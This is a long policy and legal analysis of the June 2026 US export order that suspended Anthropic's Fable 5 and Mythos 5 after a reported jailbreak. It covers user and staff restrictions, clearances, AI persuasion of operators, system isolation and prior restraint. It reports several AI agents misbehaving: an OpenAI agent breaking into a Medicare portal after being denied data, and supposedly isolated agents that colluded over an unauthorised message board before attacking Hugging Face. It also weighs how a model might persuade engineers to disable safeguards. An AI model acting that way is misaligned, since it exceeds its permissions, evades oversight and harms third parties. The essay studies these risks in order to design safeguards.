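The June order barred only foreign nationals, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. Anthropic shut the models down for everyone because it could not tell which users were foreign nationals and risked criminal penalties if it gave any of them access.

Even a good filter would not have been enough to comply with the order. Suppose a service has 10 million users, 6 million of them foreign, and a filter recognises 99 per cent of the foreigners. It would miss 60,000 people, and each one would put the provider in breach. If the order had required only reasonable efforts, the provider could easily have complied by using the same filter, and the 4 million Americans could have kept their access.

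Nationality is also unusually hard to check. A user's internet address gives a rough location, but the order covered a French engineer visiting Boston and not an American in Paris. A passport is not enough either, because the export rules treat a foreign citizen with a US green card (permanent residence) like an American, but not one on a work or student visa. Many businesses also build Claude into their own products, and Anthropic then sees the business's account, not the person typing.

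The third step of the proportionality test is to ask whether a narrower measure would have protected the public adequately. This step should apply to an order's practical effect, at least when officials could foresee it. An official told Axios that taking the models offline was the goal, which suggests that officials did foresee that effect. The two models differ in whether a narrower measure would have been adequate.

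Officials had few good alternatives for Fable 5 on 12 June. A precise classifier did not yet exist. Anthropic could perhaps have sent all work on software flaws to Opus 4.8 for a few weeks, using the rerouting it already had. Anthropic said the reported technique consisted of asking the model to read code and fix the flaws, so the rerouting would have had to cover a lot of ordinary programming. That would have annoyed programmers but left the model available to everyone else. It is uncertain whether this would have stopped a determined attacker, and officials who believed the bypass opened the model's full abilities could reasonably have doubted it.

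The case for withdrawing Mythos 5 was much weaker. Anthropic had deliberately applied fewer safeguards for the roughly 50 organisations that used it, so they had little need for a jailbreak. It also knew who these organisations were. Amazon's finding was therefore no reason to cut them off. The reported suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos would be a better reason, but it would mainly justify checking the list of organisations and removing any doubtful ones.

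Two weeks later the government adopted a narrower restriction. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter of 26 June, which lifted the licence requirement for named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Nobody had to sort individuals by nationality any more. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but could return first because the government knew who would be using it.

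Commerce could probably have exempted the existing users on the first day, subject to later checks. Its best defence is that officials already distrusted some of Anthropic's choices and needed time to go through the names. That might excuse a delay of a few days.

### Identity checks and their cost to privacy

One remedy is for providers to learn their users' nationality in advance. *The Off Switch*, a commentary by the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka, calls the June shutdown a privacy paradox because collecting less data about users led to more of them losing access. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. Greenberg Traurig advises both developers and businesses that use AI tools to consider whether they need such controls.

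With reliable records, Anthropic could have filtered users more accurately and kept serving Americans in June. This would not have helped foreigners, including the British hospitals and researchers who reportedly lost access. Companies with staff in several countries would still have had to divide their teams.

Checking every user's identity would burden everyone. The provider would hold identity records for perhaps hundreds of millions of people, alongside conversations in which many of them discuss their health, marriages or politics. Thieves and some governments would want those records. People without the right documents would lose access, and others would stop asking sensitive questions once their names were attached. Governments would also be more tempted to exclude a nationality if it were easy to do. The order in June was at least politically damaging, because Americans had to be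 shut off too.

The checks would also work worst against the people they are meant to stop, because a foreign intelligence service can borrow or steal an American identity. They would still block ordinary foreign users who give their real identities, such as a student in Lyon.

It therefore seems hard to justify checking everyone who uses a general chatbot. Checks are much easier to justify for the small number of people who want a model's most dangerous functions. They already have to apply, and an employer or professional record is better evidence of their purpose than a passport. A provider can also reduce the risk by paying a separate company to examine the documents and report only whether the applicant qualifies, so that nobody stores the documents with the conversations.

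### What defenders and testers lose

People who repair software flaws have some of the best reasons to use a model that finds them. Project Glasswing gives a rough idea of how much of their work a ban interrupts. By early June, its first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about eight weeks, or around 1,250 a week. A similar number of organisations used Mythos 5. If they worked at that pace, two weeks without it delayed about 2,500 discoveries.

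The actual harm was probably smaller than this number. Anthropic says checking and repairing flaws is now the slow part of the work, so many teams would have had a backlog to work through. Some may have gone back to the April version of Mythos, which the order did not name. And a delayed discovery hurts someone only if an attacker finds the flaw first. But one missed flaw in a widely used program can be very expensive, and an average is a poor measure of that risk.

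A ban also restricts defenders more than attackers, because security teams at banks and power companies obey it while criminals use whatever they can get. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Anthropic benefits from the view that it should keep selling to defenders. But if its forecast is even roughly right, defenders have only a short head start, and a suspension of a few weeks uses up a noticeable part of it.

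Narrower measures harm defenders too, but less visibly. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that Fable 5's cautious settings would turn away some legitimate security work. OpenAI admits the same about GPT-5.6, and it argued that government-approved access should not become the norm because it keeps the best tools from defenders and others. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic was offering Mythos 5's abilities through security companies' products. A small firm can use these products to benefit from the model without Anthropic vetting it separately. Anthropic had also set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for repairing open-source software and critical infrastructure.

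Testers are a much smaller group, and excluding them is particularly unwise because their results help officials decide whether a restriction should continue. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Under the reported terms of the June order, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let the institute test those safeguards again.

A developer can let outside testers use a model that is unavailable to the public. In November OpenAI named four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo's access includes some models OpenAI has not yet released. OpenAI still decides whom to invite, so a government that wants independent evidence may need to write an exemption for testers into the restriction.

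### Starting broad and narrowing later

The argument for restricting broadly at first is that restricting too much is easier to correct than restricting too little, since a government can restore a service within hours but cannot recover stolen medical records. On the first day, nobody knows how far an attacker could extend a bypass, and a narrow block covers only the reported technique.

How long this argument holds depends on what investigators find. Suppose a full suspension costs $20 million a day, including the value of the defensive work it prevents, and a narrow block costs $2 million. If attackers can extend the bypass, they will do $500 million of damage a day that only the full suspension would stop. Officials first estimate a 10 per cent chance that attackers can extend it. The full suspension then prevents an expected $50 million of damage a day for an extra $18 million, so it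 is worth the cost. Three days later, tests lower the chance to 2 per cent. The expected benefit falls to $10 million a day, which is less than the extra cost, so the government should switch to the narrow block.

Governments may not switch when the numbers justify it. An official who reopens a service will get the blame for the next attack, but nobody will blame him for flaws that defenders failed to find while it was closed. The company also negotiates from a weaker position once its product is offline. In June the government took 14 days to readmit the first Mythos 5 users, although their identities were known from the start.

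Reddie prefers to combine safeguards, monitoring and vetting of users, and accepts that some misuse will get through. This is sensible for day-to-day operation, but it may not be enough in the first hours after someone discovers a serious bypass. A government could then suspend public access for a few days, exempting known defenders and testers from the start. The exemption carries some risk. The Next Web reports that a small group from a private online forum gained access to Mythos without permission on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release. A provider that keeps a model running for selected users should monitor their accounts more closely than usual and be able to cut off any one of them without shutting out the rest.

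## Restricting the people who run the system

A developer's staff can keep running a model after customers lose access to it, and some can copy the weights or turn off the safeguards. The June order barred foreign staff because of their nationality. A government or an employer might also exclude people because it doubts their loyalty, because their work doesn't require the model, or because the model may have influenced them. Each reason needs different evidence and leads to a different remedy.

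| Reason | What the decision-maker should have to show | Suitable remedy | When access should return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | The person's immigration status, and why it matters for this model | A licence or exemption for the staff concerned | When the licence arrives or the rule ends |
| Suspected disloyalty | Facts about that person's conduct or ties | Suspension, followed by written reasons and an appeal | When the person has answered the suspicion |
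| Lack of need | The person's current duties | Access limited to what the job requires | When the duties change |
| Influence by the system | Signs that contact with the system has distorted the person's decisions | Other work for a while, and a colleague to check those decisions | After a break and an independent check |

Officials or managers who mix up these reasons can do harm. If they tell a suspected spy that his job no longer requires access, he never learns of an accusation he might have disproved. If they exclude a whole nationality "for security", colleagues may start to suspect people there is no evidence against.

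### Foreign employees and the deemed-export rule

The June letter applied to Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States through the deemed-export rule. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), an employee's home country is the one where he or she most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Green-card holders, recognised refugees and people with asylum are exempt, according to BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, an older guidance document.

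An employer ordinarily needs a licence to give a foreign employee access to a technology only if it would need one to send that technology to the employee's home country. It therefore often needs a licence for a Chinese engineer but not for a Canadian one doing the same work. The letter required a licence for every country for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which removed this distinction.

Commerce had a better legal argument for restricting some employees than for restricting customers. An engineer who handles source code receives something the rule expressly covers, and one who handles the weights has the technology itself. But an Anthropic recruiter who asks Claude to improve a job advertisement sees no more of the model than a customer does. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), notes that the letter appeared to control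 the model itself, not only its weights or source code, which Commerce had never done before. On that reading, the recruiter also needed a licence.

The ban could also have delayed the repair. Engineers have to run the jailbreak against the model, study the answers, retrain the classifier and try again to build a better one. Rozenshtein's warning that the order might exclude the researchers needed for this work was therefore serious, although the number of engineers who had to stop is not publicly known. Rozenshtein also expects that lasting controls like these would make it very difficult for American developers to keep the foreign specialists they depend on.

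A government has reason to worry about employees. An engineer who can copy the weights is far more useful to a foreign intelligence service than a customer account, and a hostile government may threaten an engineer's relatives who live there. But some American citizens also have relatives in such countries, and most Canadians don't, so nationality is a poor substitute for asking about a particular person's ties.

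The letter of 26 June exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes Lutnick's explanation that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for trusted partners to use the model. In the published passages, he gave no separate reason for readmitting Anthropic's own staff. Axios reported that he also reserved the right to change the licence requirements, so the employees could still lose their exemption.

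The exemption did not cover Fable 5. For four days, Anthropic could let a French engineer use the version with fewer safeguards but needed a licence to let her use the more heavily protected version of the same model. There is no obvious security reason for this. The two sides were probably still negotiating Fable's public release, and nobody dealt separately with staff access. When Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, Lutnick's announcement, quoted in Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, expressly included deemed exports.

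President Clinton's *Executive Order 12968* (1995) set American rules for access to classified information that are stricter than export law but more selective. An agency may give a foreign employee with special expertise limited access for a specific project if there are compelling reasons. It must be able to investigate the last ten years of the person's life, and it may not show them anything the United States would withhold from their home country. Commerce could have used a similar test in June to admit engineers from close allies within days, starting with those working on the repair.

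### What employers may do about citizenship

The Immigration and Nationality Act generally forbids American employers from hiring or firing people based on citizenship status. The US Department of Justice's *Understanding the Immigration and Nationality Act's Anti-Discrimination Provision* lists the protected groups as US citizens and nationals, recent permanent residents, refugees, and people granted asylum, which leaves out engineers on temporary work visas.

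The two laws are therefore fairly compatible, because this ban on citizenship discrimination does not protect most of the people whom the export rule restricts. The U.S. Code's *§ 1324b* (2020) also allows distinctions that an employer must make to comply with a law, regulation, executive order or government contract. An employer that withholds a controlled model from visa holders is probably complying with the ban, but one that also withholds it from green-card holders as a precaution is not, because export law does not require it.

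Employers often get this wrong. The U.S. Department of Justice's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) reports that investigators found companies breaking the law because they misunderstood the export rules. *Justice Department Secures Agreement with General Motors and Announces a New Resource* describes the department's settlement with the carmaker, which it found had discriminated against non-citizens. The department advises employers to check citizenship only for jobs that involve controlled items, and to keep this separate from the check on whether someone may work in the country.

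The law treats national origin differently from citizenship. An employer may not exclude an American engineer because she was born in China, and a separate civil rights law also protects foreign workers from national origin discrimination. BIS states that the export rules do not regulate employment, so they do not require a company to dismiss anyone. A company can usually comply by moving an engineer to a different model until it receives a licence. However, this may not help a specialist whose visa depends on the job she can no longer do.

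Customers have the same problem on a smaller scale. Greenberg Traurig notes that a business may give its foreign employees access indirectly, for instance through an internal tool that sends their requests to a restricted model. *Thought for the week*, Hengesbaugh's commentary for privacy professionals, advises American companies to know which staff could keep using a model under such an order. Most companies would need to ask only the people who use that model.

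### Losing a security clearance

Officials who distrust a particular person have to judge that person, and the procedure for security clearances, which permit access to classified information, shows how they can do it. Clinton's order applies to government employees and to the staff of government contractors. Someone who loses a clearance, or fails to get one, is entitled to the following steps:

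1. The agency explains its reasons in writing, in as much detail as national security permits.
2. On request, it supplies the documents behind the decision within 30 days, to the extent that freedom of information and privacy law would release them.
3. The person may hire a lawyer, reply in writing and ask for a review.
4. The agency gives written reasons for the result of the review and identifies who decided.
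5. The person may appeal in writing to a panel of at least three members, two of them from outside the security field.
6. At some point the person may appear before an official who did not carry out the investigation.

An agency head can withhold any of these steps by personally certifying that the step would reveal classified information and damage national security. Nobody can challenge the certificate. The standard for the decision also helps the agency, because officials must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. The order creates no rights that a person can enforce in court.

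If an agency decides that someone no longer needs access, the procedure is much shorter, and the person cannot appeal. This is reasonable when an engineer has moved to another project, since losing access for that reason does not reflect on his character. If he needs access again, he can usually regain it without a new background investigation, provided that his last one ended less than five years ago, he still has the same employer, and no unfavorable information about him has emerged.

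Officials can avoid giving reasons for distrusting someone by telling him that he has no need for access. Clinton forbade agencies to deny someone a review by calling their doubts about him a question of suitability for employment, but he included no such safeguard for decisions about need. An AI developer that copies this system should therefore let staff ask for a review if they believe that distrust is the real reason they were told they had no need for access.

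Courts provide little further protection. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The Navy hired Thomas Egan as a labourer at a repair base for nuclear submarines, then refused him a security clearance because of his criminal convictions, his failure to disclose some of them and his past drinking problems. Egan replied that he had already been punished for his crimes and had not had a problem with alcohol for three years. The Navy dismissed him because he could not do his job without a clearance.

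Egan appealed his dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals. The Supreme Court held that the board could check whether the Navy had followed required procedure and whether the job needed a clearance, but not whether the Navy was right to distrust him. The justices reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that granting one is a prediction about future behaviour that outsiders without security expertise cannot usefully review.

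Lower courts have extended this reasoning far. *Court Says Review of Security Clearance Dispute is “Prohibited”*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the case of Hegab, an intelligence employee who claimed that his agency had revoked his clearance for unconstitutional reasons. The judge ruled that the court could not examine the claim even if the allegations were true. Without court review, the power to revoke clearances is easy to abuse. Goldberg, writing in the Yale Law Journal, gives the example of President Trump, who announced in 2018 that he had revoked the clearance of John Brennan, a former CIA director and outspoken critic of his.

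Other authorities read the case more narrowly. In *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Law Library of Congress, Fisher (2009) argues that the dispute was only about what Congress intended in a statute, and that officials have since used the Court's wider remarks to claim almost unchecked power. Later in 1988, in *Webster v. Doe*, the Supreme Court allowed a dismissed CIA employee to bring constitutional claims.

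*Egan* concerned classified information, which is its most important limit for AI companies. Fable 5 was a commercial product, so officials could hardly have relied on the case to deny a particular Anthropic engineer access to it. If the government classified a model's weights, however, the engineers who work with them would need clearances. They could lose that work, and a court would almost certainly not review the reasons.

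### Removal without blame

The clearance procedure is slow, and being excluded is seen as a judgement on the person. The Personnel Reliability Program, which the US Defense Department runs for people who work with nuclear weapons, is designed to remove people faster and with less stigma. Commanders, medical staff and colleagues watch continuously for anything that might affect a person's reliability, and the person must report problems too. A commander with doubts can take someone off nuclear duty the same day.

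A soldier can be suspended from nuclear duty without having committed misconduct, for example because he is taking a strong painkiller or going through a difficult divorce. He returns to duty when the problem has passed, and the suspension is not supposed to count as a punishment. If doubts about him persist, the commander can remove his certification but has to give reasons, and a more senior officer reviews the decision.

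Temporary suspension from sensitive work would suit the few people who can copy a leading model's weights or turn off its safeguards. A manager could act on a modest suspicion because an employee suspended by mistake would only do different work for a few days. The employee should keep full pay, since otherwise the suspension is a punishment, even if the company doesn't call it one. A fixed review date would stop the suspension from becoming a dismissal in practice.

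The programme also has serious drawbacks. It requires close supervision of people's health and private lives, which soldiers accept more readily than software engineers would. Someone who expects to lose a valued job after admitting to depression may not see a doctor. An AI company could reduce these problems by limiting the programme to a few posts and by requiring two people to approve any dangerous step, so that safety depends less on either person's state of mind.

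### Can an AI system persuade its operators?

A loyal, healthy operator could still make bad decisions because the system has persuaded him to. The best recent evidence on how persuasive AI systems are is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that first appeared in June and covers four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 text conversations.

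In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned them to chat with an AI system or a human who tried to persuade them, or with an AI system that discussed a neutral topic. A typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes. After the chat, participants rated the proposal again. The table gives the change in ratings compared with the neutral chat.

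| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | Further points by which AI moved it |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. When 43 of them returned after practising against the AI systems that had beaten them, they still trailed by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with participants who had a neutral chat, those who talked with the AI system gave about 21 pence more and those who talked with professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more.

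The AI systems seem to have won mainly by supplying more information. They wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, their advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false.

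When the researchers contacted participants again in September, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was also no longer detectable about four and a half months after that experiment.

These results give little direct evidence about people who work with a model. The participants were members of the public who chatted with a stranger about politics, and nobody told them whether it was a human or a machine. An engineer knows she is using an AI system and probably knows its faults. The researchers also instructed the systems to persuade, so the experiments do not show that a model would try to persuade people on its own. Changing someone's mind about a policy is also far easier than getting an engineer to risk her career by disabling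 a safeguard.

Staff may also be more exposed than the participants were. They can spend hours a day with the same system for months, and Hackenburg and colleagues say the effect of repeated conversations is an open question. A system that remembers an engineer's earlier conversations could adapt its arguments to her, though this may not make them more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes one study in which personalised messages were significantly more persuasive and another in which personalisation made little difference.

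It is also hard to tell whether a model has manipulated someone who works with it. Suppose a tester spends a week with a suspended model and then recommends its release. The model may have manipulated him, or he may have learned that it is safe. If his employer treats every favourable conclusion as a sign of manipulation, nobody who has studied the model can ever speak in its favour. A better check is to give his evidence to a colleague who has not talked with the model. If she reaches the same conclusion, there is little reason to remove him. If she finds that he relied on the model's assurances, he should do other work for a while and someone else should repeat the tests.

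The experiments also suggest restricting the system before restricting the staff. A developer could make a model under investigation give short answers, or let investigators work from its test results instead of chatting with it. Most of the effect faded, which is a reason to keep any exclusion of staff temporary, though it is weak evidence about people who have worked with a model for months.

### Confinement after contact with a system

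No American statute or reported court decision appears to allow a government to confine or isolate someone because an AI system may have influenced them. The closest existing power is quarantine, which lets officials hold people who may endanger others even if they have done nothing wrong.

Quarantine law does not extend to AI. US federal officials can quarantine people only for diseases that the president has listed by executive order, such as cholera, plague and measles. The European Convention on Human Rights permits detention to prevent the spread of infectious diseases, but has no equivalent exception for dangerous ideas or machines. A legislature would have to create a new power, and courts would probably judge it by the principles they apply to quarantine.

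In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the US Supreme Court upheld a $5 fine on a man who had refused a smallpox vaccination during an outbreak. The justices accepted that the state may limit personal liberty to protect public health, and remarked that it may sometimes hold a healthy traveller from an infected ship until inspectors are sure the danger has passed. They also warned that courts could step in if a measure was arbitrary or went far beyond what public safety reasonably required. Governments often cite the case to support measures much harsher than a fine.

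The Siracusa Principles, drafted by international law experts in 1984, are stricter. They interpret the limits a state may place on rights under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The state must meet the usual test of proportionality, including using the least restrictive means, and also show that the restriction has a basis in law and responds to a pressing need. It may not apply the restriction arbitrarily or in a discriminatory way. The principles are not binding, but courts and health authorities often refer to them.

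To confine an operator under these standards, a government would have to prove that the system had influenced him in particular, that he was likely to cause serious harm as a result, and that nothing short of confinement would prevent it. It would also have to offer a prompt review, as with other emergency measures. The evidence on persuasion does not come close to proving the first two points about anyone.

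The last requirement is usually decisive. An operator is dangerous mainly because of what he can do with the system. Once the company cancels his password and takes back his equipment, he cannot release the weights or switch off a safeguard, so detaining him is unnecessary. A person with an infectious disease, by contrast, can infect others wherever he goes, even if he is barred from his workplace. The operator may still repeat the system's arguments to other people, but that is speech, and a government that detained him for it would face even greater legal obstacles.

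Judges have insisted on less severe measures even for deadly diseases. In October 2014, Maine tried to impose home quarantine on Kaci Hickox, a nurse who had treated Ebola patients in Sierra Leone. A judge refused because she had no symptoms and was therefore not infectious, and ordered health monitoring instead. In *Enhorn v. Sweden* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Sweden was wrong to confine a man with HIV without first trying less severe measures.

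Removing an operator's access might not be enough in an extreme case, such as when he has already copied the weights at a system's urging and is about to publish them. Police could arrest him on suspicion of theft, with the ordinary protections of criminal law, without having to explain how the system influenced him. If contact with a system had contributed to a severe mental illness, doctors could use the existing rules on involuntary commitment, which depend on the patient's condition and the danger he poses, whatever the cause.

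Employers have less power than governments. A company can forbid its staff to use a system and ask testers to work in a closed room without telephones, but it cannot stop them from going home.

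## Restricting what the system and its operators communicate

After a model is taken away from its users, it can still send messages, and its operators can still publish the weights or explain a jailbreak. A government may therefore want to restrict communications too. This is mostly an engineering problem for the system itself, but for people it is a restriction on speech. A ban on mentioning the restriction can also hide a mistake from those who might correct it.

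### Isolating the system

The strictest measure is an air gap, which means running the system on computers with no outside connection. Staff bring in the data it needs and read its answers on the spot. This suits a suspended model that investigators want to keep testing, but not a model with customers. It also slows simple jobs such as updating software.

An operator who needs some connection can list permitted contacts and route all traffic through a gateway, a computer that refuses any address not on the list. The list controls only where a message goes, so a message to a permitted address can still do damage. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, was researching Australian medical spending for an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports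 that the agent failed to get non-public data from one agency and then broke into another's Medicare statistics portal. It sent instructions through the portal's public reporting page, which a sensible list for that task would probably have included.

The least restrictive option is to let the system communicate but record and screen its traffic. Records help investigators reconstruct an incident, but they can't protect anyone until someone reads them. OpenAI noted the Medicare incident internally by 12 August, almost two months after it happened, following a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Automatic screening can stop a message before it leaves, but classifiers make mistakes, and a system might hide information in harmless-looking text.

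Operators can also limit how fast data can leave the system. At 100 megabytes a second, a thief could copy a terabyte of weights in under three hours. At one megabyte a second, it would take more than 11 days, which gives the staff time to notice. But such a limit would do almost nothing to stop someone from sending out a stolen password or a description of a jailbreak, since either fits in a single short message.

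An operator may also wrongly believe that a system is isolated. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined how OpenAI agents came to attack the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, and the company could redact their report. These limits weaken the report's explanation of the agents' behaviour more than its evidence that the isolation had failed.

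A government that orders isolation should therefore require proof that it works. The roughly 1,200 agents in the exchange form 719,400 possible pairs, too many to check one by one. Inspectors should instead look for anything that two agents can both write to and read from, such as a shared folder. They can also send a harmless test message from inside and see whether it arrives anywhere it shouldn't. The traffic records should be stored on a machine that the system cannot alter, and inspectors should repeat the tests whenever engineers add a tool.

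### The limits on prior restraint

A prior restraint is an official ban on speech before it is made, such as an order forbidding a company to publish a paper or an engineer to describe a jailbreak at a conference. American courts presume such bans invalid. If the state instead prosecutes a speaker afterwards, the public can at least hear what he said and judge whether the punishment is fair.

The basic procedural rules come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* in Baltimore without doing so, and a court convicted him, although the state admitted that the board would have approved the film. In the only reported case that showed how long an appeal took, a film's owner had waited four months for a first ruling and six for final success. The justices reversed the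 conviction and set three conditions for film censorship:

1. The censor must prove that the constitution does not protect the film.
2. Within a short fixed period, the censor must either grant a licence or go to court. Any ban before the court's decision may only preserve the existing situation.
3. The court must reach a final decision promptly.

The justices reasoned that a censor's job is to censor, so he may care less about free speech than an independent judge would. Maryland's highest court had overturned the board in every reported case. The justices cited as a model a New York law that guaranteed a quick hearing and a ruling within two days of the hearing's end. The U.S. Supreme Court (1968) found Chicago's system inadequate because it allowed 50 to 57 days for the administrative process and did not provide for a prompt court decision.

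Officials cannot escape these limits by calling a ban a request. A Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it considered objectionable and thanked them for their cooperation, and police officers followed up with visits. The Supreme Court held in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) that this was unconstitutional censorship. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, the blogger thezvi applies the term "prior restraint" to the White House's informal veto over who could use Anthropic's first Mythos model. He thinks a formal approval system for the most powerful models could be justified, but objects that unwritten vetoes favour well-connected companies. It is harder than he suggests to say whether a court would treat access to a model as speech, but his objection to unwritten rules does not depend on the answer.

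### The Pentagon Papers

In June 1971 the U.S. government asked the courts to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from publishing a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers six to three, four days after hearing the case. Its short joint opinion in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971) says only that the government had not met its "heavy burden" of justification.

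The stricter wording that lawyers often quote comes from individual justices. Potter Stewart, joined by Byron White, wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". William Brennan required proof that publication would inevitably cause harm comparable to endangering a troop ship at sea. He rejected bans based on what "could" or "might" happen and would not have allowed even a temporary order while judges examined such a claim. Mark and Scher, who apply the case to AI, treat Stewart's phrase as the whole Court's test, which makes the law look more settled than it is.

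Many warnings about AI would not meet Brennan's standard, because a developer who "cannot rule out" a danger has not shown that publication will inevitably cause it. But White, who thought publication would do substantial damage, ruled for the newspapers partly because Congress had passed no law authorising the ban, which leaves open the possibility that a ban authorised by Congress would be upheld. He also pointed out that the government could still prosecute a newspaper after publication.

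Brennan also noted that *Freedman* did not fit the case. Censors of obscene films were looking for material that the Constitution does not protect, while nobody doubted that it protected the Vietnam history. A fast procedure may therefore be enough for a scheme for screening out unprotected material, but it would not by itself justify banning a scientific paper.

### Research that is secret from the start

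Ordinarily, an official decides to classify a document, but the Atomic Energy Act, first passed in 1946, treats data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons as secret as soon as anyone creates the data. Mark and Scher call this "born secret". The rule covers private and academic researchers, even if they have never worked for the government or seen a classified file.

The government tested this power in 1979 against The Progressive, a magazine that planned to print Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. In a brief quoted by the New York Law Journal, the government argued that the data could be secret even if they were Morland's "original work product". Judge Robert Warren temporarily banned publication on 9 March. He wanted the order to be as short as possible and scheduled a hearing for a week later, according to *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), from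 the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. On 28 March he issued a longer injunction.

Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"* reported that Warren thought wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear annihilation. He also had a statute that covered the information, which the judges in the Pentagon Papers case lacked. As with the threshold calculation, the result of comparing these two mistakes depends heavily on how much harm one assumes.

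The ban lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. During that time, an investigator for the American Civil Liberties Union found technical reports on hydrogen bombs in a public library at the Los Alamos laboratory, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. The government reclassified the reports and closed the library. When the magazine asked Warren to lift the ban, he replied with a classified opinion that the defendants never got to read.

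The Energy Department also classified a letter in which physicists had told a senator where to find the supposed secret in public sources. Seven newspapers printed the letter. Mark and Scher write that the government dropped the case after another newspaper, the Press Connection, published a letter that gave the sources for building the bomb. No higher court ruled on the ban.

Secrecy can work when few people know something and they agree to keep quiet. Early in the Second World War, physicists in the United States withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists had made the measurement incorrectly and turned to heavy water, but they never obtained enough of it. Mark and Scher cite this history to support classifying some AI research. They acknowledge that AI research is harder to contain, because testing a new method requires no uranium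 and some of the work can be done on ordinary computers.

### Algorithms, weights and outputs

Mark and Scher expect American courts to treat an AI system's algorithms, weights and outputs differently under free speech law. Algorithms, the methods for training and running a model, probably count as speech because engineers write them in readable code, teach them and argue about them. Weights probably don't, because people don't use these trillions of numbers to express ideas to each other. The law probably protects outputs as the speech of the person using the model, but the model itself has no speech rights.

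The main precedent is *Bernstein*, brought by a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the program's source code was protected speech, but expressly left open whether object code was too. Model weights are closer to object code, since people cannot read them either. The court also found that the export rules for encryption lacked the *Freedman* safeguards, because they set no firm deadline for a final decision and allowed no court review. This finding would help an AI developer challenge an export licence requirement on its published code. But the opinion is not binding, because the court later withdrew it to rehear the case and the government relaxed the rules.

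Mark and Scher consider a licence for releasing a model easier to defend in court than classifying AI research. Classification would forbid people to share ideas, and they expect a court to demand proof of direct, immediate and irreparable harm. A licensing rule would need clear standards, a prompt decision and access to a court, and the government would have to justify any refusal. Even these safeguards might be unnecessary if the rule had nothing to do with the content of speech.

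Their distinction is useful, but it may not hold when a licensing agency tests what a model writes. An examiner who fails a model for explaining how to make a biological weapon is judging text by its content. Courts would then probably apply strict scrutiny, which requires the restriction to serve a compelling interest and limit no more speech than necessary.

Mark and Scher think that national security could satisfy this standard. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government bar Americans from training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution. The government did not have to show that an attack was imminent. But the law in that case prohibited help to named groups, while a ban on a model would also take it away from people with no connection to terrorism. A rule against answering a few dangerous questions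 fits the precedent much better.

### Is a model a product?

A simpler view is that a model is a product and that recalling a dangerous product does not restrict speech. Mark and Scher compare software to a skyscraper. The plans communicate ideas between architects and engineers, but a city can still require fire exits. American courts have upheld restrictions on software for making untraceable guns and on exports of a program that simulates nuclear reactors, because of what the software does. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI. She declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

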